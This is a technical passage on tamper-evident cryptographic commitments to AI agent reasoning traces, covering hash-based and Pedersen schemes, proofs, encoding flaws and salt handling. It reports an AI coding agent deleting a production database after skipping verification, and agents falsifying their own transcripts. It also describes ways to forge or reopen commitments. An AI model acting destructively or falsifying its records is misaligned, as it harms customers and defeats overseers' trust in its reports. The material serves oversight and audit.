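# Tamper-evident commitments for AI agent reasoning traces

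## Agent traces and what it means to commit to one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, surrounding software (the harness) carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. Most actions are tool calls, such as reading a file, running a command or querying a database. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, describes agents that make thousands of tool calls over hours or days. According to the paper, these agents typically fail by taking a wrong sequence of actions rather than by giving a wrong answer. Explaining such a failure requires the agent's trace, which is the ordered record of its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls, tool results, approvals and outputs.

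The company that built or ran an agent usually stores the agent's trace and can edit it. Cryptographic commitments limit this power. The company computes a short value from each step and publishes the values while keeping the steps private. If it later reveals a step, anyone can check the text against the published value. The check shows whether the text has changed since publication, but it is much weaker evidence of what the agent actually did.

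### What a trace contains

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, models an agent's run as a graph. Some nodes hold content, such as a retrieved document or a tool's output. Others are events, such as a tool call or a handover to another agent. The distinction matters little for committing to a trace, because either kind of node is one recorded step with links to the steps it depends on.

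The links between steps are harder to get right than the steps themselves. A log in time order shows that an agent read a file and then ran a command, but not that the file led to the command. Wang and colleagues sort links by where they come from. The harness emits some as it runs (this call produced this output), a person or another model infers some afterwards, and the agent declares the rest, as when it cites a source. They rate declared links weakest. *AgentTrails* (2026) presents software that reconstructs links from chronological logs, but acknowledges that no benchmark with known right answers exists for judging the result. A commitment fixes an inferred link as firmly as one the harness logged.

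### The deleted database

Suppose a coding agent deletes a live production database that customers depend on, thinking it is working on staging, a test copy. Its trace has eight nodes.

| Node | Step | Content | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request | A user asks the agent to repair a failing login in staging | – |
| 2 | Plan | Wipe the staging database and reload it | 1 |
| 3 | Retrieved file | A configuration file with a database address and an access token | 2 |
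| 4 | Reasoning | Text weighing whether the address belongs to staging or production, and settling on staging | 2, 3 |
| 5 | Approval | A field for human sign-off, which reads "none" | 2 |
| 6 | Tool call | The delete command, with the address and the token | 3, 4, 5 |
| 7 | Tool result | The hosting provider's reply that the deletion succeeded | 6 |
| 8 | Final report | The agent's message to the user about what happened | 1, 7 |

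Something very close to this happened on 24 April 2026 to PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when a single command deleted the production database and its backups. The founder, Jer Crane, said the agent had misused a root API token, a credential with full access. The OECD's incident-monitor entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), puts the outage at 30 hours. In July, Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (2026) reported a similar loss, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook production for a test environment and backups restored only part of the data.

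The developer would want to keep several of the eight nodes private. Node 3 contains a working credential and perhaps a customer's code. Node 1 contains the customer's words. Nodes 2 and 4 contain the model's reasoning, which Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out of their recorder, recording the proposed action instead. They point out that reasoning text varies across providers and versions and raises intellectual property and privacy concerns, and that a model provider's contract may forbid logging it.

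Committing to node 4 without revealing its contents would meet the property and privacy concerns, since outsiders would see only the commitment. This would not help if a contract forbids logging the text, and an operator that rents a model may never receive the raw reasoning.

The developer has the least to lose by revealing nodes 5, 6 and 7, which cover much of what an inquiry needs. For this kind of accident, Bindschaedler and colleagues want the post-mortem to establish which tool call ran, which guardrail evaluated it and whether a human approved it. But node 4 bears most directly on why the agent went ahead, so a court may want to read it most, and the developer has strong reasons to withhold it.

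### Who holds the trace and who wants to check it

Five parties have a stake in the record. The developer builds the model or the agent and wants to protect its methods. The operator runs the agent on its own systems and wants to protect its customers' data and know whether its approval step worked. The user wants the request kept confidential and wants to receive the product they were promised. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) notes that people who reach a model over the internet cannot tell which version is answering them, and it may be a cheaper one than they paid for. An auditor or regulator wants to inspect particular steps without having to trust whoever supplies them. A court wants the same, but usually later, when the other parties are already in dispute.

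The developer and the operator are often different companies, and either may hold the trace. After the deletion, both have reasons to alter it. If node 4 contains a sentence like "this could be production, but I will proceed", the developer looks careless and has a reason to remove it so that the deletion looks like honest confusion. The developer would also benefit if node 5 showed that the operator's engineer had signed off, and an operator that had promised its customers human review might want the same edit.

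Bindschaedler and colleagues describe an operator "incentivized to rewrite history". Their formal threat is an attacker who takes over the machine running the agent and then edits, deletes, or reorders log entries, or shows different versions of the log to different people (equivocation). They add that once the attacker controls the machine, no logging scheme can guarantee that new entries are trustworthy; it can only protect the earlier ones.

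Agents can also tamper with traces. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into a hacking incident, relied on transcripts that OpenAI held. The agents had falsified parts of some of these transcripts.

Ordinary logging tools offer little help here. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper-evidence, signing or hardware attestation in the descriptions of the observability and provenance systems they compared. They conclude that a trace from such a system is exactly as trustworthy as whoever holds it.

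### Commitment schemes

A commitment is a short value that fixes a message without revealing it. A scheme for making commitments consists of three algorithms:

- Setup(λ) → ck. This produces public parameters ck for a chosen security level λ. The developer must not be able to pick them to its own advantage, a condition that matters most for Pedersen commitments.
- Commit(ck, m; r) → c. This takes a message m and a fresh secret random value r, and returns the commitment c.
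- Verify(ck, c, m, r) → accept or reject. Some textbooks call this step Open.

The pair (m, r) is the opening. In the simplest schemes, including those built from hash functions, Verify reruns Commit on m and r and compares the result with c. Selective opening means revealing the pairs for chosen nodes, say 5 and 6, without revealing the others.

The message m is a string of bytes, so the harness must first write each node out in one fixed form. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) treats this as a security issue, because two systems can otherwise hash different byte strings for what is meant to be the same event.

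Cryptographers define the two properties that matter as games against an adversary, and Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give them in their standard form. In the binding game the adversary plays a cheating developer. It may choose everything, including the commitment, and it wins by producing one c with two openings, (m, r) and (m′, r′), where m ≠ m′ and Verify accepts both. The scheme is binding if, for every efficient adversary,

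Pr(adversary wins) ≤ negl(λ),

where negl(λ) stands for a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in λ. In the example, the developer cannot publish one commitment for node 5 and later open it as "none" to one reader and "approved" to another.

In the hiding game the adversary plays a curious outsider. It names two messages m₀ and m₁, an honest committer flips a fair coin b and hands over Commit(ck, m_b; r), and the adversary guesses b′. The scheme is hiding if, for every efficient adversary,

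|Pr(b′ = b) − 1/2| ≤ negl(λ).

This test is demanding because the adversary chooses the messages. Even someone who knows that node 5 reads either "none" or "approved" must be unable to guess which one better than chance.

The hiding game concerns a single closed message. A trace has many, and they overlap. For example, the reasoning in node 4 probably quotes the file in node 3. Bellare, Hofheinz and Yilek studied what happens when an adversary sees some openings out of a related set. They proved that any statistically hiding scheme (one that leaks next to nothing even to an adversary with unlimited computing power) stays secure. They also showed that the usual black-box proofs from standard computational assumptions cannot establish this for perfectly binding schemes. Node 6 contains the access token from node 3, so opening node 6 in full reveals the token under any scheme. To prevent this,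 the developer has to anticipate the problem and commit to the sensitive field separately.

No scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding, where "perfectly" means with no chance of failure, even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Suppose a scheme is perfectly hiding and c is a commitment to the message "none". Some random value r′ must also produce c from the message "approved", because otherwise an outsider with unlimited computing power could rule "approved" out. But a developer with the same power could find r′ by search and open c as "approved", so the scheme is not perfectly binding. Conversely, if a scheme is perfectly binding, each commitment matches only one message, and an outsider with unlimited computing power can find that message by trying every message with every random value until one pair produces the commitment.

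At least one of the two properties must therefore depend on some computation being infeasible. Each can hold either unconditionally or relative to a complexity assumption (Damgård and Nielsen, 2002). Pedersen commitments, built from exponentiation in an algebraic group, are perfectly hiding but binding only under an assumption. With salted hashes, both properties depend on the hash function. The choice matters for a record that may not be checked until years later. If the assumption behind binding fails in the meantime, the developer can open an old commitment to a different trace. If the assumption behind hiding fails, anyone who kept a copy of the commitments may learn the private steps.

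### Digests, signatures, encryption and timestamps

Four other tools often appear beside commitments, and each proves something different when someone checks it.

- A digest is the output of a hash function on a message with no secret randomness added. It proves that a file matches the one hashed earlier. It does not reliably hide the file: anyone can hash "none" and "approved" and see which one matches node 5.
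- A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key endorsed this exact message. A developer can sign two contradictory versions of node 4, and both signatures will verify.
- Encryption keeps a message from people without the key, and by itself proves nothing about the past. With some widely used ciphers, a person who chooses the keys can craft one ciphertext that decrypts to two different texts.
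- A timestamp proves that some data existed no later than a certain moment. The event that the data describes may have happened earlier, or never.
- A commitment, once opened, proves that this is the message its maker fixed when the commitment was made. It carries no date and no name, so in practice developers need to combine it with a timestamp and a signature.

The date matters especially, because a developer who commits to node 4 the morning after the accident is bound to whatever version it wrote that morning. Luck and colleagues demonstrate the danger of committing late in a related field, the certification of models by cryptographic proof. In their attack, the commitments work as designed, but the company sees the auditor's test data before committing to its model and builds its training data around the test. The model passes with over 99% accuracy, then scores below 30% on fresh samples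 from the same distribution.

All of this makes a trace tamper-evident, which is weaker than tamper-proof because anyone with access can still change the record, although a check will reveal the change. Brömme states explicitly that such a layer prevents none of the misconduct it helps to detect. If the developer erases node 4 along with its random value, the published commitment still shows that the developer committed to something, but no one can recover what it was.

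### Four questions about an opened node

Suppose the developer opens nodes 4 to 6 for an auditor and every check passes. Because the commitments are binding, the auditor can tell that nobody has altered these three nodes since they were committed, provided that someone else held the commitments before the developer had a motive to change them. This assurance requires an outside copy of the commitments, called an anchor, and a structure that also fixes the order of the nodes.

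A commitment cannot prove that the record is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal because their recorder protects only the events that reach it. Brömme describes an attack in which a compromised logging pipeline suppresses the real exchange and commits to a harmless substitute. Evidence of completeness has to come from a second observer. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes one arrangement, in which three interceptors (on the tool connection, in the command shell and on the file system) record what the agent does, and a separate process scores the agent's own account against the interceptors' records.

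A commitment does not prove that the stated model produced the text. A node can carry the label "Claude Opus 4.6", but the label is only more text, and a commitment will preserve it even if it is false. Balan et al. and Luck et al. describe a stronger remedy, in which the developer commits to the model itself and supplies, with each output, a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model computed it. Such a proof convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

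The last question is whether the reasoning text reflects the real cause of the action, which researchers call faithfulness. Wang and colleagues treat reasoning text as something the model emitted, not as an observation of the computation behind its behaviour. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored memory it never mentions. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that, after the PocketOS deletion, the model wrote that it had guessed and skipped verification. A commitment to that statement would prove that its wording had not changed since the commitment was made, but determining whether guessing really was the cause would take experiments on the model.

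## What is proved about hash-based commitments

The simplest way to commit to a node uses only a hash function, a public procedure that turns a string of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, outputs 256 bits (32 bytes). A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same output. SHA-256 has more possible inputs than outputs, so collisions must exist, but nobody has published one.

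To commit to node 5, whose approval field reads "none", the harness takes four steps:

1. It writes the node as a string of bytes m in an agreed format.
2. It draws a salt r, which is 32 random bytes from a secure generator.
3. It computes C = H(r || m), where H is SHA-256 and || means joining two strings end to end.
4. It publishes C, which takes up 32 bytes however long the node is, and keeps r and m private.

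To open the node, the developer hands over r and m. The auditor checks that r is 32 bytes long, computes H(r || m) and compares the result with C. Setup only requires agreeing on the hash function and the salt length, so the developer has no parameters to rig.

### Binding

Suppose a cheating developer produces one C with two openings, (r, m) and (r′, m′), where m ≠ m′. Both pass the check, so H(r || m) = H(r′ || m′). The two inputs must differ, because r and r′ are each 32 bytes long and identical inputs would therefore give m = m′. The developer has thus found a collision. Any method of cheating also finds collisions, with the same chance of success and almost no extra work, so the scheme is binding if H is collision-resistant.

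The argument relies on the auditor checking the salt's length. Without that check, a developer could commit to "not approved" under the salt r, then claim that the salt was r || "not " and the message was "approved". Both openings give the same bytes, so the developer doesn't need to find a hash collision.

A current draft, *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), allows this trick. It proposes a format for recording whether an agent had permission to use a tool. The format accepts salts of 16 bytes or more, and one of its optional commitments hashes the salt followed by the value. Unless the verifier also fixes the salt length, a payment of 150 under a 16-byte salt has the same commitment as a payment of 50 under the 17-byte salt made by appending the character "1" to it. The draft's main construction avoids the problem by hashing the salt and the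 value as labelled fields of one object.

How hard is it to find a collision? The generic method is to hash many different inputs and wait for a match. After q evaluations there are about q²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so

Pr(collision) ≈ 1 − exp(−q²/2²⁵⁷).

After q = 2¹²⁸ hash evaluations (about 3.4 × 10³⁸), the chance of a collision is 39%. A machine computing a trillion hashes a second would need roughly 10¹⁹ years to do that many. A developer who wants one commitment to open as either "none" or "approved" can hash "none" with half of the salts and "approved" with the other half. Only matches between the two halves help, so this takes about 1.4 times as many hashes as finding any collision.

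The developer has to do all this before publishing C. Someone who committed honestly to node 4 and wants to change it after the accident needs a second input that produces the same C. This is called finding a second preimage, and brute force takes about 2²⁵⁶ evaluations. With MD5, an older hash function, anyone can now produce collisions on a laptop, but no practical second-preimage attack exists. If SHA-256 were broken in the same way, honest commitments made before the break would still be binding, but an auditor would need an anchor to show that a commitment was that old.

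### Guessing an unsalted message

Without the salt, the commitment is a plain digest, H(m). It is still binding, by the same argument, but anyone who sees it can tell whether node 5 contains "none" or "approved" by hashing both and comparing. An adversary who chooses those two messages in the hiding game therefore always wins, and the same attack works against any scheme without randomness.

Adding more fields to the node gives limited protection against guessing. Suppose node 5 also contains a timestamp in milliseconds and the outsider knows only the day. There are then 86.4 million possible times and two possible values, or about 173 million candidates, which a single graphics card can hash in under a second. Tool names, model versions, prices and phone numbers can be guessed the same way, and researchers have used this attack to re-identify people in published data.

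Long reasoning text is much harder to guess. Even if a reader could narrow each word of a 300-word passage to two options, 2³⁰⁰ candidates would remain. A nearly correct guess doesn't help, because changing one character changes the whole digest.

However, a digest lets a reader confirm an exactly correct guess. A journalist with a leaked copy of node 4 could check that it was genuine without the developer's cooperation. A rival who knew nodes 1 to 3 and had access to the same model could rerun the step and compare digests. Language models often produce slightly different text on each run, so a failed match would prove little, but the rival could keep trying. If node 8, the final report, followed a template in which only the customer's name changes, an outsider would only have to try each name.

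Plain digests also reveal repetition. If the agent reads the same configuration file for two customers and the nodes contain nothing else, their digests are identical. A fresh salt for each node prevents both the guessing and the matching.

This protection fails if the developer publishes some other value computed from the same node. Suppose node 6 records its dependence on node 5 by including node 5's plain digest. When the developer opens node 6, the auditor can use that digest to test guesses about node 5's contents, even though node 5's commitment is salted. Links between nodes should therefore contain commitments instead of plain digests.

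### Hiding

Collision resistance alone does not make the salted scheme hiding. Suppose H is collision-resistant and H*(x) is H(x) followed by the last bit of x. Any collision in H* is also a collision in H, so H* is collision-resistant too. But H*(r || m) reveals the last bit of m. In the standard ASCII encoding, "none" ends in a 1 and "approved" ends in a 0, so this bit reveals the value of node 5. Nobody suspects SHA-256 of leaking like this, but a proof of hiding needs an assumption that rules it out.

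The usual assumption is the random oracle model, which treats H as a completely random function that everyone can evaluate only by asking for one output at a time. In this model C is a random string unrelated to the message until the adversary asks for an input beginning with the right salt. With q queries and a 32-byte salt, that happens with probability at most q/2²⁵⁶, so

|Pr(b′ = b) − 1/2| ≤ q/2²⁵⁶.

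An outsider attacking a whole log needs to guess only one of its n salts, which raises the bound to nq/2²⁵⁶. Farley requires 16 bytes of salt and recommends 32. For a log of a billion nodes and an attacker who can compute 2⁸⁰ hashes, the bound is about 1 in 260,000 with 16-byte salts and 2⁻¹⁴⁶ with 32-byte salts.

Unlike a random oracle, SHA-256 lets anyone who knows H(x) and the length of x compute the hash of x followed by certain padding and an ending of their choice, without knowing x. An outsider could therefore turn C into a commitment to a longer message that starts with m. This does not reveal m, and the outsider cannot open the new commitment until the developer opens the old one. HMAC, a standard way of combining a hash function with a secret key, prevents such extensions. If the salt serves as the key, hiding follows from the weaker assumption that nobody without the key can tell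 HMAC's outputs from random strings.

Halevi and Micali (1996), in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing*, showed how to avoid these additional assumptions. Their scheme is statistically hiding, and its security proof assumes only collision resistance. A version of the idea, with sizes to suit SHA-256, works as follows:

1. Draw a random string x of 768 bits and compute y = H(x).
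2. Draw a random matrix A of zeros and ones, with 256 rows and 768 columns, and compute Ax modulo 2, which is a string of 256 bits.
3. Compute b = Ax ⊕ H(m), where ⊕ adds two strings bit by bit modulo 2.
4. Publish (y, A, b). To open, reveal x and m.

A developer who opens this commitment to two messages m ≠ m′ has found a hash collision. If the two openings use different values of x, both values hash to y. If they use the same x, then H(m) = Ax ⊕ b = H(m′).

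Hiding holds because y does not determine x. There are 2⁷⁶⁸ possible strings x and only 2²⁵⁶ possible values of y, so on average about 2⁵¹² strings remain possible after an outsider sees y. Multiplying x by A condenses this remaining uncertainty into 256 bits. By the leftover hash lemma, a standard result, the statistical distance between Ax and a uniformly random string is at most 2⁻¹²⁹, even for someone who knows y and A. Ax therefore masks H(m) in b almost as well as a one-time pad would, and no amount of computing raises the chance of guessing the message in the hiding game above 1/2 + 2⁻¹²⁸.

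If the matrix is constant along each diagonal, 1,023 bits are enough to describe it, and the bound still holds. The full commitment then takes 192 bytes instead of 32.

The simple salted hash cannot match this guarantee. Even if SHA-256 behaved like a random function, an outsider with unlimited computing power could try every 32-byte salt with the word "approved". In about 37% of cases, no salt would produce C, so the outsider could rule out "approved". Halevi and Micali's scheme is better for reasoning text that must stay private for decades. Bellare, Hofheinz and Yilek's theorem on related openings also applies to that scheme.

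### Encoding records as bytes

The binding proof covers byte strings, but an auditor reads records with named fields. A scheme can therefore fail in the conversion between records and bytes, even if its hash function is flawless.

Brömme warns of a milder failure, in which one record has several encodings. JSON, the text format that most agent software uses for structured data, allows the same fields in any order and with any spacing. As a result, an honest opening can fail, and a dishonest developer can blame a real mismatch on formatting. The remedy is canonical serialization, a rule that gives each record exactly one encoding. Farley uses a published standard that sorts the field names and removes optional spaces. Even with this standard, leaving a field out and setting it to null produce different bytes.

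It is worse when two records share one encoding, because the developer can then open the commitment either way. Suppose a harness joins the fields of a tool result without marking where each one ends:

| Record | Customer | Rows deleted | Joined bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 2500 | 172500 |
| B | 172 | 500 | 172500 |

The developer can commit to record A and later claim that the agent deleted 500 rows belonging to customer 172. The salt does not prevent this, since it is the same in both openings. Writing each field's length before its contents does, because record A becomes 2:174:2500 and record B becomes 3:1723:500. A separator such as a comma works only if no field can contain a comma. Farley bans joining policy files before hashing because the file sets ["ab","c"] and ["a","bc"] would be indistinguishable, and says a delimiter would only move the ambiguity elsewhere.

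The encoding must also specify what each value is for. If the harness commits only to the word "approved", the developer can present a commitment from yesterday's run as today's node 5, or move it from a spelling check to the human sign-off. Domain separation prevents this by adding labels to the hashed bytes, so that a commitment made for one purpose cannot serve another. Farley includes the field name in each commitment. A trace also needs the run's identifier and the node number. When developers join commitments into a tree, they need another label to distinguish recorded nodes from the tree's internal hashes.

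*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) provides evidence that such mistakes are common even in published cryptography. Naskrecki had AI agents attack existing constructions and a human review their findings. Eight constructions failed at their stated parameters or claims. One recurring cause was variable-length encodings without boundaries. One scheme's hash gave two printable messages of equal length the same digest, and one commitment scheme opened to every message. Each failure was one level above the mathematical assumption that was supposed to guarantee security. For a committed agent log, the code that writes nodes as bytes deserves at least as much scrutiny as the choice of hash function.

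### Deriving, leaking and destroying salts

An agent that makes thousands of tool calls needs thousands of salts, and the developer must keep every one, because a node without its salt cannot pass the check. It is easier to store one master key K and recompute each salt when needed:

rᵢ = HMAC(K, run identifier || i),

where i is the node number and both fields have fixed lengths. To anyone without K, these salts look like independent random strings, so the commitments still hide their messages. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMMARK*, use a similar derivation in a system that helps an owner prove which agent wrote a set of stored memories. They compute the secret value for each commitment from a key and the context of the decision. Whatever goes into the derivation must differ every time. If two nodes share a salt and have the same content, their commitments are identical and outsiders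 can see the repetition.

Opening node 5 reveals r₅, but the auditor learns nothing from it about K or the salt for node 4. If a salt leaks while its node is still closed, that node's commitment offers no more privacy than a plain digest. Someone who has r₅ can find the approval field by computing two hashes, while someone who has r₄ can only confirm an exact guess at the reasoning. If K leaks, all the nodes under it lose their protection, including future ones until the developer changes the key. If each run has its own key derived from K, a leaked run key affects only that run. The developer can also open a whole run to a court by handing over the text and the run key.

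None of these leaks weakens binding, because the cheating developer in the binding proof already knows every salt. A thief who steals K can guess the contents of short fields but cannot change them.

Salts also let developers delete text from the log. Suppose a user asks for the removal of node 1, which contains the user's own words. The developer erases both the text and r₁ but keeps the commitment, so the rest of the log still verifies. If the developer erased only the text, anyone with the salt could check guesses at the text against the commitment. Once both are erased, nobody can prove that a surviving copy of the text is what the developer committed to, since finding a salt that fits would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. This does not settle whether the deletion counts as erasure in law.

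Derived salts make deletion harder, because K can regenerate r₁ at any time. To delete it, the developer would have to compute and store all the other salts, then destroy K. A separate key for each customer is more practical. Farley allows derived salts only if erasing one person's master secret leaves other people's commitments unaffected, and recommends a fresh random salt for each field as the default. With either method, outsiders cannot verify that the salt or key was destroyed. A forgotten backup may still contain the salt, and a developer who claims to have destroyed r₄ after an accident may be hiding it.

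### Quantum search and recent cryptanalysis

A large quantum computer would weaken SHA-256 without breaking it. Grover's algorithm searches N possibilities in about √N steps, which reduces the number of steps needed to find an input for a given output from 2²⁵⁶ to roughly 2¹²⁸. Farley concludes that hash-based commitments need no change.

Short salts leave less margin against quantum attacks. An outsider with a quantum computer who suspects that node 5 reads "none" can use Grover's algorithm to search for a salt that fits. The search takes about 2¹²⁸ steps for a 32-byte salt but only 2⁶⁴ for a 16-byte one. At a billion steps a second, a single machine would need almost 600 years for 2⁶⁴ steps. Extra machines help less than in an ordinary search, since a hundred of them give only a tenfold speed-up. A 16-byte salt still leaves too little margin for a record that should stay private indefinitely,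 and 16 more bytes take almost no storage.

A quantum algorithm by Brassard, Høyer and Tapp can find a collision with about 2⁸⁵ hash evaluations, but it also needs a quantum-readable memory holding about 2⁸⁵ hash values. Farley judges that known quantum methods do not beat the classical 2¹²⁸ attack with any practical amount of memory or time.

Researchers also look for weaknesses in SHA-256 itself. It processes each input block in 64 steps, and they measure progress by how many steps an attack covers. For about a decade after 2013, the best practical collision covered 28 steps. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* describes an attack that took 1.2 hours on 64 processor threads. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended practical attacks to 35 steps. A follow-up, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to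 39 Steps* (2026), reduced the complexity of a 36-step attack to 2⁵⁸·¹, which is within practical reach, and gave the first 38-step attack, with a complexity of 2¹⁰⁴·³. The method produced no effective attack on 39 steps of SHA-256.

These results do not cover 26 of SHA-256's steps. The computation required also grows by a factor of about 2⁴⁶ between 36 and 38 steps. Published preimage attacks, which would be the greater threat to old commitments, reach 45 steps but are barely faster than brute force. So no known attack produces a collision in full SHA-256, though practical attacks have gained seven steps in a few years after a long period without progress.

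AI could speed this up. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had improved an attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128, a widely used cipher. The cryptographer JP Aumasson argued in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) that the attack didn't threaten AES, and that the model's failure to find a stronger one was perhaps the more significant result. AES and hash functions both belong to symmetric cryptography, which doesn't use public keys, so that failure is mildly reassuring about SHA-256.

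Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December 2026 that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that Mozilla understands the advance to affect at least one widely used public-key system, and that in March 2027 Google Chrome will stop trusting certificate authority keys that use the elliptic-curve algorithm ECDSA P-256. Both details suggest that the weaknesses are in public-key algorithms rather than hash functions.

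The companies also said that the US government's post-quantum standards were unaffected. One of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, has versions built from SHA-256, so the statement is further indirect evidence that SHA-256 is sound. It is weaker evidence that collisions are hard to find, because SLH-DSA depends mainly on the difficulty of finding preimages.

The signatures that identify who made a commitment are more vulnerable. Farley's format requires support for Ed25519, an elliptic-curve scheme, but recommends a post-quantum scheme for new deployments. A developer can switch schemes without changing the commitments. But anyone who breaks the old scheme could forge the developer's signature on a false commitment and backdate it. An auditor would then need an anchor from before the break to tell which signatures are genuine.

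## What is proved about Pedersen commitments

With a salted hash, the developer can only open a node or keep it closed. Suppose every tool call in a trace records what it cost, and an auditor asks whether the agent stayed within its budget. The developer would have to open every amount to answer. Pedersen commitments let the developer prove the total, or only that the total is under a cap, while keeping the amounts closed. The drawback is that binding depends on the hardness of a problem that a large quantum computer could solve.

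The scheme dates from a 1991 conference. *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) uses it to let people who each hold a share of a secret check that their shares are consistent. The scheme differs from an earlier one only in how the participants choose two public values, g and h.

### Discrete logarithms and the construction

The scheme works in a group of prime order, which is a set of q elements, where q is prime, with a rule for multiplying any two of them to get a third. Any element g other than 1 generates the whole set, meaning that the powers g^0, g^1, ..., g^(q−1) include every element exactly once, and higher powers repeat the cycle. Arithmetic on exponents is therefore done modulo q, and because q is prime, we can divide by anything except zero.

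If a = g^x, then x is the discrete logarithm of a to the base g, or log_g a. Computing a from x takes a few hundred multiplications even when q has 256 bits. Nobody has published a fast way to compute x from a on an ordinary computer, and the discrete logarithm assumption is that no such method exists.

Pedersen's group consists of whole numbers modulo a large prime p, but most current systems use points on an elliptic curve, where an element takes only 32 or 33 bytes. Papers on curves usually write the operation as addition, so g^m h^r becomes mG + rH. On a good 256-bit curve, the best known attack without a quantum computer takes about √q ≈ 2¹²⁸ steps, roughly as many as finding a collision in SHA-256. Some curves of similar size are weaker. Condrey (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, uses the curve BN254 and puts its strength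 at about 100 bits.

The scheme has three steps:

1. Setup publishes g and h, two elements other than 1, such that nobody knows log_g h.
2. To commit to m, a whole number from 0 to q − 1, the harness draws a blinding value r at random from the same range and publishes C = g^m h^r.
3. To open C, the developer reveals m and r. The auditor checks that both lie between 0 and q − 1, computes g^m h^r and compares the result with C.

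A toy example uses p = 23, q = 11, g = 2 and h = 3. The group consists of the eleven distinct powers of 2 modulo 23: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6 and 12. Suppose a tool call cost $5 and the harness draws r = 4. Then g^5 = 9 and h^4 = 12 modulo 23, so C = 9 × 12 = 108, which is 16 modulo 23.

The auditor's range check serves the same purpose as the salt-length check in the hash scheme. Without it, the developer could open this commitment as a cost of $16, because 2^16 = 2^5 modulo 23.

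### Perfect hiding

As r runs from 0 to q − 1, h^r takes each value in the group exactly once, and so does g^m h^r for any fixed message m. A random r therefore makes C a uniformly random element of the group, whatever m is. An outsider playing the hiding game receives a value with the same distribution for both messages, so Pr(b′ = b) is exactly 1/2.

In the toy group, exactly one blinding value fits each possible message when C = 16:

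| m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 |

An outsider who works out this whole table still learns nothing about the cost, because the harness was equally likely to draw any of the eleven blinding values.

Perfect hiding also meets the condition of Bellare, Hofheinz and Yilek's theorem, so the unopened commitments in a trace stay secure when the developer opens related ones. By contrast, *On definitions of selective opening security* reports that no encryption scheme was known to meet the strongest version of the definition.

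The proof assumes that every blinding value r is random and independent. If two commitments share an r, dividing one by the other cancels it and leaves g^(m₁−m₂), and anyone can find m₁−m₂ by trial if it is small. Deriving all the blinding values from one master key, as in the salt scheme, also removes perfect hiding, because an outsider with unlimited computing power could try every key and see which one yields a plausible log.

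### Binding and the trapdoor

Suppose a cheating developer can open C both as (m, r) and as (m′, r′), where m ≠ m′. Write h as g^x. Since both openings give C, their exponents agree:

m + xr = m′ + xr′ (mod q), so x = (m − m′)/(r′ − r) (mod q).

The division is possible because r = r′ would force m = m′. Anyone who can produce two openings can therefore compute log_g h almost immediately. If computing log_g h is infeasible, so is producing two openings. *Automated Cryptographic Analysis of the Pedersen Commitment Scheme* (2017) gives computer-checked versions of this proof and the proof of hiding.

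The equation also works in reverse. Someone who knows x and one opening of C can open it as any other message m′ by choosing

r′ = r + (m − m′)/x (mod q).

In the toy group, h = 3 = g^8, so x = 8. To turn the $5 cost into $7, the developer computes r′ = 4 + (5 − 7)/8, which is 1 modulo 11. The auditor's check passes, since g^7 h^1 = 13 × 3 = 39, which is 16 modulo 23.

The developer therefore must not choose h alone. It could pick x first, publish h = g^x, and then open every commitment to any value it liked. An h chosen this way looks exactly like an honestly chosen one. Pedersen suggested that a trusted centre choose g and h, or that the participants generate them jointly using a coin-flipping protocol.

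A simpler method is to hash a public phrase to a group element and use the result as h. Anyone can repeat the calculation, which doesn't reveal log_g h. Trying many phrases doesn't help the developer much, because they would need one that hashes to a power of g they had already computed. Finding such a phrase takes about as much work as computing a discrete logarithm.

The hash must produce the element h itself, not its exponent. In the toy group, the developer could hash the phrase to a number from 2 to 21 and square it, because the squares modulo 23 are the elements of the group. If the developer instead hashed the phrase to an exponent u and set h = g^u, anyone could compute u, which is the trapdoor.

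### Text and numbers

A message must be a number below q, which on a 256-bit curve limits it to about 31 bytes of text. The word "none" fits, but reasoning text rarely does, so the harness has to hash longer text and commit to m = H(text) mod q.

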